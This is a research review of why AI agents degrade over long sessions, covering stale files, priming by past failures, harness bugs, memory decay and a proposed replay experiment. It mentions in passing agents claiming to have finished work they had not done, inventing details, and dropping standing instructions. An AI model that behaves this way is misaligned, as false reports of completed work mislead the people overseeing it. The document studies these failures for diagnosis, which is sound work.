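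Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *CORVUS*, removed only outdated and duplicate copies of files from the context. In runs with Claude Sonnet 4, 26% of file reads were repeats. The team changed the harness so that the context contained only the current version of each file, refreshed before every step, and left the agent's other tools and prompts unchanged. Across 573 programming tasks and four models (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, and Qwen3-Coder 480B), the average input shrank by 9 to 50% and the agents needed up to 37% fewer steps, but they solved about as many tasks as before.

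This is a fairly direct test of interference, at least from old files. Removing stale copies also shortened the input, so the success rate should have risen if either the copies or the length had caused the failures. Stale copies seem mostly to have slowed the agents down. An agent that tries to replace text that is no longer in the file gets an error message, reads the file again and carries on. A stale design decision could do more lasting harm, since no tool reports an error when the agent follows it. Each run also covered only one task, whereas a developer may give an agent many different tasks in one session.

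### Search agents that stop early

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied agents that answer obscure questions by sending queries and reading pages. They tested four large open models (GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5) on three benchmarks, with context windows of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and at most 100 turns. An LLM judge sorted the runs into four final states:

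- **Confident answer:** the agent believes its answer meets all the criteria in the question.
- **Uncertain answer:** the agent answers, but its reasoning mentions unresolved doubts.
- **Give up:** the agent says it can't find the answer.
- **No answer:** the agent reaches the limit on turns or tokens.

Human readers agreed with the judge on 98.7% of a sample of 300 runs.

In short runs, the agents' wrong answers were more often confident. As runs got longer, accuracy dropped sharply, and most runs ended with the agent giving up or offering an uncertain wrong answer. The researchers call both outcomes inconclusive search failures. These failures occurred long before the context window was full. On the BrowseComp benchmark, GLM-4.7 gave up in 38.6% of runs and gave an uncertain wrong answer in another 19.6%, after an average of only 28 tool calls.

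The long runs are mostly attempts at hard questions, so some of this pattern would appear even if length did no harm. Xia and colleagues therefore looked at questions that a model usually answered correctly, and found that many of the failed runs on those questions also ended inconclusively. This suggests that the agents stop too soon on questions they could answer, but it doesn't establish that length makes them stop.

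The researchers also had a judge label each step by whether the agent was struggling, meaning that it was repeatedly failing or making no progress. Among runs of similar length, those with a larger share of struggling steps more often ended inconclusively. Longer runs also ended inconclusively more often than shorter runs with a similar share of struggling steps.

The apparent effect of length could come from the number of failures in the history, so this result may not be evidence for both explanations. Struggling was measured as a share of steps, and if that share is half, a run of 60 steps contains 30 struggling steps while a run of 20 contains 10. The judge also counted remarks such as "not enough evidence yet" as struggling. An uncertain ending is defined in similar terms, so some of the correlation comes from the definitions. A hard question can also cause both the struggle and the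 failure.

The comparison of remedies is more useful. The table shows GLM-4.7's results on BrowseComp.

| Method | Correct | Inconclusive failure | No answer | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 33.8% | 58.2% | 0.0% | 28 |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 49.0% | 1.4% | 41.6% | 63 |
| Summary every 10 turns | 44.0% | 0.2% | 48.8% | 65 |
| Summary when the agent struggles | 46.8% | 1.6% | 43.4% | 59 |
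| Old tool output discarded at 32,000 tokens | 46.0% | 33.6% | 10.2% | 46 |
| Tool output kept for the last 3 turns only | 42.0% | 39.0% | 5.8% | 50 |
| The same, plus a summary at 32,000 tokens | 44.6% | 31.0% | 12.8% | 50 |
| Sub-agents that return only summaries | 44.0% | 3.8% | 42.6% | 66 |

Every remedy raised accuracy but also made the agent search for longer. With a summary at 32,000 tokens, inconclusive failures fell by 56.8 points, but correct answers rose by only 15.2 points. The other 41.6 points were runs in which the agent kept searching until it ran out of turns, without giving an answer.

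Discarding old tool output leaves the agent's remarks about its failed searches in the context, whereas summarising replaces them. When both were triggered at 32,000 tokens, inconclusive failures were 33.6% after discarding and 1.4% after summarising, and for Qwen3.5 they were 19.4% and 2.4%. Priming predicts this difference, because an agent whose context is full of failed searches is more likely to continue that pattern and conclude that it can't find the answer.

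But the agent may also be making a reasonable inference. Thirty failed searches are evidence that the thirty-first will fail too, and an agent that has forgotten most of them has less reason to quit. The summarised context is also probably shorter, so context length could also be a cause.

Asking the agent to continue, at most twice per run and with its history intact, lowered GLM-4.7's inconclusive failures only from 58.2% to 57.8%. Something in the history evidently influenced the agent more than the instruction did.

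The researchers also varied how long Qwen3.5's history could grow before a summary replaced it. Raising the limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens increased inconclusive failures, in which the agent quit, from 2.4% to 20.2%. Accuracy fell only from 46.6% to 45.0%, which could be chance.

Xia and colleagues describe these remedies as test-time scaling, which means using more computation to get better results. To check how much of the gain came from the extra computation, they ran the plain agent several times on each question, excluded runs that ended with the agent giving up or expressing doubt, and took a majority vote among the rest. With the same number of tool calls, this matched or beat the best remedy on the xbench-DeepSearch benchmark. The best remedy still did better on BrowseComp and the related BrowseComp-Plus, so managing the history seems to help there beyond the extra searching.

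The best remedy also depends on the model. Sub-agents were the best option for Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, with 54.0% correct, but had no particular advantage for GLM-4.7. The study includes no closed models, because their developers usually hide the reasoning that the judge has to read.

### What a shortened history loses

Shortening an agent's history can cause symptoms that developers blame on a full context. Zhang and Yakobson built an agent that runs materials simulations over several days, and describe three stages of forgetting as a harness prunes the history. The agent first loses exact file paths and parameter values. It then loses track of how many rounds it has completed and what counts as finished, so it repeats or contradicts earlier decisions. Finally, it forgets its whole plan and may start over.

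They give no counts, but the middle stage closely resembles what Crosley saw after 90 minutes and attributed to context-window pressure. The cause here would be too little history rather than too much. When an agent contradicts an earlier decision, a developer can check for this by looking at whether the decision is still in the context. Zhang and Yakobson's agent keeps the full record on disk, with a one-line summary of each step written at the time, and looks up details when it needs them.

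The timing of the summary may also matter. *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* reports avoiding automatic compaction because it makes the model summarise when its context is fullest. The sessions it describes often exceed 300,000 tokens. If context pressure is real, the summary could be some of the model's worst writing, and the next session starts from it. The paper calls this a working theory and raises a good objection, that the model also knows the most about a session at its end.

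### Fresh sessions that inherit code

Restarting a session leaves the code in place. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents repeatedly extend programs that they wrote themselves. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with 3 to 8 stages, for 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Later stages add two more languages, searches based on the structure of the code, automatic fixes, and then three further languages. The agent never sees the tests or the upcoming stages. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent has to choose its own design.

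The agent starts each stage in a fresh container with the new specification and the files from the previous stage, but none of the earlier conversation. Any decline from stage to stage therefore can't come from context that built up over earlier stages, or from the agent copying its earlier messages. The agent can still copy its earlier code, though. Context pressure within a single stage is also possible, since a larger program gives the agent more to read, and the average cost per stage more than doubled between the first and the last.

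The researchers measured quality in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how far the program's complexity is concentrated in a few overgrown functions. Each function $f$ gets a mass

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}$$

where $CC$ is its cyclomatic complexity (roughly, the number of independent paths through it) and $SLOC$ its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. As an invented example, take a program with one function of complexity 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions of complexity 3 and 16 lines. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones 12 each, so erosion is 200/320, or about 63%.

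None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. These tests include those from earlier stages, so one old bug can make every later stage fail. But the pass rate on the core tests, which cover the main features of the current stage, also fell, from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. By the end, it handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a shared helper would have been enough.

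Erosion also rose over time in 53% of 196 human-written Python projects. The researchers estimate that it grows about five times as fast per step in agents' code, but a step in the benchmark adds a substantial feature to a young program, while a step in a human project is a sampled commit that may change very little. The difference in average erosion is more convincing, at 0.68 for agents and 0.34 for a wider set of 473 human projects. Erosion was similar in obscure and famous human projects.

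The newest models may have the same problem. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* (2026), Horthy ran six of the problems, with a total of 30 stages, on more recent models. Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol each strictly passed 10 stages (33%), and two runs of Kimi K3 passed 8 and 7. All of them accumulated defects as the problems went on. Horthy says the test is too small to be conclusive. The 33% also can't be compared with GPT-5.5's 14.8%, because it comes from a different selection of problems.

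### Copying bad code or struggling with it

Horthy's explanation is that agents imitate what they read in the repository, so one poor decision becomes a precedent. (His company sells tools for keeping developers in control of agents' code, so he has a commercial interest in this view.) This would be implicit priming through files, and a restart would not fix it. But bad code is also harder for people and models to extend, and an agent that copied nothing would still have trouble with a 240-line function. The later stages may also be harder in themselves, since searching by the structure of code is much more demanding than searching for exact text.

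SlopCodeBench can't separate these causes because it has no condition in which an agent continues from clean code. Two of its results do count against ugly code as the main reason for the failures. Erosion and the share of duplicated code at one stage had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018 and −0.042). The number of lines had a somewhat stronger correlation (−0.212), so size seems to matter more than ugliness, although the measures may miss the most harmful design mistakes.

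Orlanski and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the instructions. When they told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21. The model's strict pass rate also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%, so the cleaner code did not make the later stages easier to pass. Across the models they tried this on, quality usually still declined from stage to stage at about the same rate as without the instructions. If bad code led agents to write more bad code, an agent with a cleaner start should decline more slowly. The similar rate is only indirect evidence against that explanation, because erosion can't exceed 1, and code that is already bad has less room to get worse.

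A better experiment gives agents the same task on different inherited code. In *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, either a human or an agent made the first change to a project, and an agent then attempted the same follow-up task. When an agent had made the first change, success on the follow-up was 1 to 13 percentage points lower, depending on the model (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 or MiniMax 2.5), and complexity and verbosity increased more.

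So inherited code can do harm without any inherited conversation. Imitation would explain the larger increase in complexity, but the agent may also have to write clumsy code to work around a clumsy design. An experiment could test this by giving the agent two programs of equal size and identical behavior, one clean and one messy, and asking for a new feature that needs no changes to the old code. If the agent still writes messier code next to the messy program, imitation is a better explanation than the difficulty of working around the design.

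### Files an agent writes for itself

Many agents also inherit notes. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested how well memory survives across sessions, with 10 memory systems, 6 models and more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each. They distinguish four kinds of "aging":

- **Compression:** the agent loses details as it writes and rewrites its memory.
- **Interference:** similar entries crowd out the one it needs, even if no fact has changed.
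- **Revision:** a fact changes and the agent uses the old version.
- **Maintenance:** an event such as a change of model removes something the agent knew.

An agent can make a mistake when it writes to memory, retrieves from it, or uses what it retrieved. To find out which, the researchers ask the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent works normally. In the second, a perfect search returns the relevant entries from the agent's own memory, along with any competing ones. In the third, the agent instead receives the relevant passages from the original conversations. If an agent scored 50%, 65% and 90% (invented figures), the researchers would attribute about 15 points of the loss to retrieval, 25 to writing, and 10 to using the information.

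This matters for restarts, because a handover is a memory that the agent wrote. If the new session fails because the handover omitted something, neither a bigger window nor a better search will help. Zhu and colleagues also found that agents became very bad at questions that depend on a whole series of updates, such as how often a value had changed, even when the full history was in the context and nothing had been lost in writing. When they replaced the model that maintained a memory, the memory could lose facts it had previously kept, so a developer who switches models halfway through a project may see what looks like context rot.

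These questions test whether an agent can recall and combine facts, not whether it picks up bad habits from its notes, which is the subject of *The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary*. The paper comes from a two-person Japanese calligraphy business. Nine of its agents loaded between 9 and 122 kilobytes of their own notes at the start of every session. At roughly four characters per token, the largest file is about 30,000 tokens, so the notes alone would not come close to filling a modern context window.

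In one case of interference, an agent confidently repeated an outdated line from its notes three times, and each time only checking the original source corrected it. Another agent's status file had turned into a log of the times someone had corrected the agent, and the agent read this log before doing anything else. It seemed hesitant and defensive in its sessions, and coaching did not change that. The team suspects a loop in which the log makes the agent tentative, the tentativeness leads to more corrections, and these go into the log.

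If that is right, the way the log is written primes the agent, an effect the controlled experiments have barely tested. But the team acknowledges that it measured only the size of the files, not the harm they did. Perhaps this agent had harder work, which would explain both the corrections and the caution. Rewriting the log as a neutral list of rules would be an easy test.

The team first tried written rules against long entries, which had no effect. It then emptied some of the files, on the theory that an agent copies the length and style of what it reads. One agent's session file shrank to 2 kilobytes, but its status file had meanwhile grown to 66 kilobytes, with references to 144 past sessions. Imitation of the session file therefore can't fully explain the agent's long entries. Either the agent was also copying the status file, or it writes long logs even without an example to copy.

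## How to tell the explanations apart in production

A team that runs agents every day can test the explanations on its own model and tasks. A plot of work quality against session length is the obvious first step and will probably slope downwards, but it can do so even if no individual session gets worse as it goes on.

### Why a plot of quality against length misleads

Hard tasks take longer, and failures also lengthen a session. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), a study of how agents use computing resources, describes a case where an agent took many turns because it kept retrying after failures. A plot of work quality against session length would show a real correlation there, but it would make it look as if the long session caused the poor work, when the poor work caused the long session.

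The same problem affects *CirrusBench* (2026), which tests agents on real customer service cases from a cloud company. Success falls as the number of checkpoints needed to resolve a case rises, and the paper attributes this partly to small early errors that build up. That may be right, but cases with many checkpoints are probably also harder.

Easy tasks also finish early, so the sessions still running later are mostly hard ones. Suppose half of a team's sessions are easy, with 95% of steps correct, and half are hard, with 80% correct. If the easy sessions all end within an hour, average accuracy falls from 87.5% in the first hour to 80% afterwards, even though accuracy stays constant within each session.

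In *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026), agents worked on 75 machine-learning tasks for up to six hours, and their responses got shorter on average over time. But each average pools recent responses from all the tasks, and an agent that finished in two hours contributes nothing to the fifth hour's average. The drop could therefore reflect a change in which runs are being averaged. Comparing the early and late hours of only the runs that lasted all six hours would remove this problem. Even then, shorter responses aren't necessarily worse.

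Missing sessions can also make the decline look too small. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. An LLM rated each session's success, with an average score of 73.2 out of 100. The paper calculates that if 10% of all sessions had been abandoned without a record and deserved a zero, the true average would be 65.9. At 30%, it would be 51.2. If developers mostly abandon sessions that have gone on too long, the recorded long sessions will look better than long sessions as a whole.

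Late steps also differ from early ones. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 automated Claude Code sessions. Most agents had a standing instruction to begin every new or changed function with a fixed comment. In the main set of runs, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. At that rate, compliance that started at 80% would fall to about 63% after 15 more functions.

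That average covers tasks with very different results. The odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function when the agent built an analytics dashboard, but showed no clear overall trend when it added a login system. Compliance seemed to recover late in the sessions mainly because the agent was by then writing more page and layout files, where it had complied all along. In the dashboard task's component files, compliance fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% among the last. McMillan noticed the decline only after collecting the data, so the finding needs independent replication.

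Commits (saved sets of changes) that shrink during a session don't necessarily mean the agent is getting worse. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one commit, the number of changed lines fell from commit to commit. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools show the same pattern, with a somewhat slower decline. This is probably because work on a feature tends to end with small corrections.

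Finally, users change what they ask for. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. So users often ask for repairs late in a session, whereas their first prompt is usually a request for something new. Users also changed the goal partway through 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0% of the others. In those sessions, an agent that contradicts an earlier decision may be doing what the user wants.

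Users also decide how long a session gets. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of published studies and practitioners' writing, mentions developers who branch off a new conversation when the context grows too long. It drew on 96 sources about sessions that lose direction, 54 of them empirical studies, and concludes that they show the problem occurs but not how often or under what conditions.

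### Harness faults that look like model decline

The harness, the software around the model, can also cause the decline. In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude had got worse (Nolan, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, *Fortune*, April 14). On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness.

| Change | In effect | Models affected | Reported result |
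|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| Old reasoning removed after an idle hour, then at every turn because of a bug | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Instruction to write less between tool calls and in final answers | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop in one evaluation of the two Opus models |

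The bug in the second row shows how a harness fault can look like context rot. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Anthropic's servers no longer had the earlier computation stored, so the next request was slow and expensive. Anthropic intended to make that request smaller by removing Claude's old reasoning once. Instead, Claude Code removed all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn until the session ended. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude's context still contained its earlier actions, but less and less of the reasoning behind them.

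The bug made the context shorter, and it could only affect a session that had been open for over an hour. A plot of quality against elapsed time would therefore have shown a decline after the first hour, with the symptoms that people usually blame on a full context window. Copied errors may have added to the trouble, but they weren't the original cause. Starting a new session would have fixed the problem, and the developer would probably have concluded, wrongly, that the old context had been too long.

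These faults can't account for Crosley's observations, since he made them in January and February. They also can't account for problems in agents built directly on Anthropic's API, which Anthropic says was unaffected. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took the report to mean that the harness was at fault, not the models. The evidence suggests he is right, but all of it comes from Anthropic, which doesn't say how many sessions each fault affected.

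Anthropic's own tests missed the bug at first. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal changes made it harder to reproduce, so confirming the cause took over a week. A team can make such faults easier to find by recording the exact request that the harness sends at each turn, along with the versions and settings of the harness and model. The team could then compare sessions that had an hour's break with sessions that didn't, before and after each update. If only the sessions with a break got worse, and only after the update, the update would be the most likely cause.

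### What logs can show on their own

Comparing steps within one session is better than comparing long sessions with short ones, because the user and the project stay the same. A team can score each step by whether it worked (for example, whether an edit passed the tests) and fit a model such as

$$\log\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}} = a_i + b\,L_{it} + c\,F_{it} + d\,X_{it}$$

Here $p_{it}$ is the chance that step $t$ of session $i$ succeeds, $L_{it}$ is the number of tokens in the context, $F_{it}$ is the number of failures in the last ten steps, and $X_{it}$ describes the kind of step. The term $a_i$ gives each session its own starting level, so an easy session isn't compared with a hard one. If quality falls as the context grows, $b$ should be negative, and if it falls after recent failures, $c$ should be negative.

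Tokens and failures usually rise together, but not always. An agent may add 20,000 tokens by reading one huge file without making a mistake, or fail ten one-line commands and add few tokens. These cases provide most of the evidence for telling the explanations apart, so the team should check that it has enough of them.

A negative $c$ still doesn't prove copying, because an agent also fails repeatedly when it reaches a hard part of the job. The best evidence comes from points where the user moves on to something unrelated. If the agent has just failed five times to fix a bug and then does unusually badly on a routine request in another part of the project, the bug's difficulty is a less likely explanation.

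Over many short sessions, a statistical bias can also hide part of a real copying effect. In a session of ten steps with one failure, every step after the failure succeeded, so the failure seems to have made the next steps safer. Simulating sessions with a constant error rate and running the same analysis on them shows what value of $c$ to expect without copying.

Another method is to look only at first failures, as Serval did with the ledger. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measures the time until an agent fails using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live. If the hazard (the chance of a first failure) rises across equally difficult steps, that suggests length or interference is the cause. Easy and hard tasks need separate hazard calculations. When they are combined, the sessions with hard tasks fail and drop out first,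 so the overall hazard can fall even if it is constant or rising within each group.

The timing of the decline can also help tell the explanations apart. In *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work through bioinformatics studies over several turns, every agent tested lost 0.06 to 0.12 points by the second turn, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an early drop doesn't fit well with the idea that agents get worse only when the window is nearly full, although a single turn can contain a lot of work. Subtasks that depended on the agent's earlier answers also had lower scores than independent ones. Mistakes carried over from those answers could explain this, but the dependent subtasks may also be harder.

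The largest study of real sessions, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), suggests that some problems carry over from one session to the next. The study used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. After a session with such an episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. A new session normally starts without the old conversation, so a full context or imitation of earlier messages can't easily explain this difference. The agent could be copying bad code from the files, or some projects may be harder and some developers more demanding.

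Tang and colleagues attribute only 4.3% of the episodes to lost context, but this may understate the effect of long contexts. They put 36.5% in a category for failing to follow a clear instruction, which either context pressure or priming could cause. They couldn't determine the cause of another 26.9%. The LLM's labels for causes agreed with those of human experts only 72% of the time.

Their method is also limited for studying session length, because the judge saw less of each long agent turn in longer sessions. To fit sessions into the judge's context, the researchers cut long turns to a maximum that ranged from 5,000 characters down to 500 in the longest sessions. A team comparing early and late steps should give its judge the same amount of text for each. Developers also often fix small mistakes without mentioning them, so a log with no complaints may still contain many errors.

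### The replay test

Logs can provide clues about which explanation is right, but testing it requires changing the history and keeping everything else the same. A replay test restarts a recorded session from a saved point many times, with one feature of the history changed. Each version of the history is called an arm. The basic test has four arms: the history is either short or long, and its errors are either corrected or left in.

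1. **Choose the sessions.** Use a rule set in advance, such as every tenth session that reaches turn 60. If the team picks only sessions that were going badly, some replays will do better by luck.
2. **Save everything at the chosen turn.** This includes the files, any database, the exact history the model received, and the versions and settings of the model and harness.
3. **Choose the next task.** It must be the same in all four arms, have an automatic check, and need nothing that only some of the histories contain.
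4. **Build the four histories.**
5. **Run each arm many times.** Start every run from a fresh copy of the files, and mix the arms in random order so that a change in the provider's service affects them all equally.
6. **Score the results without knowing which arm they came from.**

Before running the edited versions, it's worth replaying the original history unchanged, both through the harness and directly through the API. If the agent does much better through the API, the harness may be at fault. This test could miss a bug like Anthropic's, which appeared only after a real pause of over an hour, so it should include such pauses if users take them.

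McMillan's instruction would suit a replay test well, since a program can check for the comment. The median first omission came at the fourth function, and in runs with an omission, compliance afterwards was 55%. The agent may have been copying its own functions without the comment, or those runs may have contained harder work. To find out, an experimenter could save a session after ten functions, make one version with the comment in every function and another with it in only half, then ask for the same eleventh function in each. The files would have to match the history in each version, so the test would measure copying from the files and the history together.

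### Building the four histories

The easiest mistakes to use are ones that the agent made and later repaired, because the files at the saved point are then correct whichever version of the history the model reads. The healed version replaces each mistake and its repair with a correct step, plus some harmless steps to keep the length the same. Using repaired mistakes avoids the problem Pakhomov and colleagues had, where a healed history no longer matched the actual state of the environment. However, a history of repaired mistakes also contains examples of recovery, so this design may underestimate the effect of unrepaired failures.

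The next task should allow the same kind of mistake without using anything the old mistakes affected. For example, if the agent misused a database function in the billing code, the next task could need the same function in the search code. The old values from the billing code would be irrelevant to that task, so interference would be less likely to explain a difference.

For the length comparison, the team can start with a short history of perhaps 20,000 tokens, in a healed version and a version with errors, and make a long copy of each by adding the same 100,000 tokens of filler. Old tool output from unrelated parts of the project works well as filler because it is ordinary text that the agent didn't write. Placing the filler before the errors keeps the errors equally recent in the short and long versions. If the harness displays the tokens remaining, that figure must be the same in all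 four arms.

The filler must not contain near-copies of the code the agent needs. *Your Context Window Is Lying to You* (2026), by the IT services company Hexaware, suggests that such copies can lower scores. It reports 1,296 coding tests on Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In one experiment, adding separate files made no clear difference, whether they were similar or unrelated. But inserting one similar, incorrect function into the relevant file lowered GPT-5.4's score from 68.8% to 37.5% and each of the two Claude models' scores by 12.5 points.

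One company got this result from only 16 runs per model in each condition, and nobody has replicated it. Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers, including its own. Every run was a single call with no session history, so the experiments can't show anything about priming.

Another Hexaware experiment is a reason to score more than one outcome. As the input grew from 5,000 to 200,000 tokens, the share of Opus's answers with invented details rose from 63% to 77%. Opus earned full marks in 87% of runs at 5,000 tokens and in 60 to 70% at every larger size, so its accuracy was "fairly stable", as Hexaware describes it, only beyond the shortest input. With 30 runs at each size, these figures are imprecise. A replay test could likewise record both whether the agent ran the tests and whether it claimed to have finished work it hadn't done.

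### When edited text looks foreign

If someone rewrites an agent's mistakes by hand, the model may react to the unfamiliar style as well as to the corrected content. The edited step may also contradict the steps around it. Sinha and colleagues had this problem when they changed models' answers but left the original reasoning above them. Their artificial reasoning traces matched the new answers, but the style of those traces may also be unfamiliar to the model.

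A better method is to have the model write both the correct and the wrong version of each step. The experimenter returns to the point just before each mistake and samples several continuations from the same model. She puts a correct one in the healed history and a wrong one of similar length in the other, then reruns the tools so that their output matches.

It also helps to replace some correct steps with other correct steps, using the same method, as a control. If this alone changes the success rate, the editing itself is affecting the results.

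Reasoning that the provider hides is harder to handle because the experimenter can't edit it. She could remove it from all four arms, but Anthropic's bug shows that this may make an agent forgetful. She should therefore run the unedited replay both with and without the old reasoning. If removing it makes a large difference, the four-arm test's results may not apply to the live agent.

### A worked example

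Suppose a team runs the test and gets these success rates (all invented):

| | Healed history | History with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 60% |
| Long | 76% | 54% |

The errors lower the score by 20 points in the short history and 22 in the long one, or 21 on average. The extra length lowers it by 4 points when the history is healed and 6 when it has errors, or 5 on average. The two causes barely strengthen each other, since the effect of the errors is only 2 points larger in the long history.

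The number of runs matters as much as these averages. To compare success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in two separate groups, the number of runs needed in each is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it is real (80% power). Detecting a difference between 80% and 60% takes about 80 runs per arm. Detecting a 5-point difference, such as 76% against 71%, takes about 1,200 per arm.

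With 80 runs in each of the four arms, the margin of error on both average effects is about 10 points. The team would estimate that errors lower performance by 11 to 31 points, and that the effect of length is between a 5-point gain and a 15-point drop. It could conclude that errors matter, but not that length is harmless. Since each average uses all four arms, about 650 runs per arm would be enough to detect the 5-point effect of length. Detecting the 2-point interaction would take about 16,000 runs per arm, so almost no team should try.

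A team with a small budget could start with only two arms, the long healed history and the short history with errors. The long healed history should do worse if length is the bigger problem, and the short one should do worse if errors are. In the example, the rates are 76% and 60%, a difference that takes about 130 runs per arm to detect. This design can't estimate the effects of length and errors separately, but it compares the two explanations most directly.

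These calculations treat every run as independent. Eighty replays of one session measure that session precisely but are weak evidence about the rest of the team's work. Replaying each of 20 sessions four times per arm would be more representative. The team should then compare the arms within each session, much as Mittal used the same task instances in every condition, so that differences in difficulty between sessions don't obscure the result.

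Scoring several steps per run can also reduce the number of runs needed. McMillan estimated that 50 runs per condition gave at least a 98% chance of detecting a 15-point change in compliance, because each run produced about ten functions to check. Functions from the same run tend to resemble one another, so ten of them provide less information than ten separate runs, and McMillan's analysis allowed for this.

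### Errors by another agent, token budgets and stale facts

Even a clear effect of errors doesn't show why they do harm. Three further comparisons can narrow this down.

To test whether it matters who appears to have made the errors, the experimenter moves the agent's earlier steps into a log and labels it as a different agent's work. She does this for both the healed history and the one with errors, because the log format might itself change the results. If the 20-point gap disappears, the errors do harm mainly when the model appears to have made them. If it remains, authorship matters little. The gap may well remain, because the wrong drafts in Cheng and colleagues' experiment did harm although most of the models hadn't written them.

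One test changes only the stated number of remaining tokens, for example from 800,000 to 10,000, and keeps the history the same. Cognition did a less controlled version of this when it gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a larger context window than it used. The test is worth running only if the model normally sees its remaining token count. Besides task success, the team should record how often the agent stops early or skips its tests.

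Stale facts can be tested separately from errors by adding several old values of a setting to the healed history. Each value was correct when the agent wrote it, but the next task needs the current one. The control adds the same amount of text about settings the task doesn't use. If success falls only with the old values, interference is responsible. Both histories must include the current value, or the agent will lack the information it needs.

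The table lists the result that would count most strongly against each explanation.

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Constant error rate | A clear difference between any two arms on the same next task |
| Context pressure | The long healed history does as well as the short one, with enough runs to rule out a drop that would matter |
| Copying of errors | The short history with errors does as well as the short healed one, again with enough runs |
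| Interference | Stale facts make no difference to tasks that need the current value |
| Belief that space is running out | Changing the stated budget changes neither success nor early stopping |

Each of these results applies only to the model, tasks and lengths in the test. A team that finds no effect of length at 120,000 tokens hasn't shown that 500,000 would be safe. Even if a test finds no effect of errors, the agent may still copy a terse or hurried style.

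If all the arms do equally well while live sessions keep getting worse, the cause is probably something the replay holds constant or leaves out, such as harder tasks late in the day, changes in what users ask for, or a fault in the harness.
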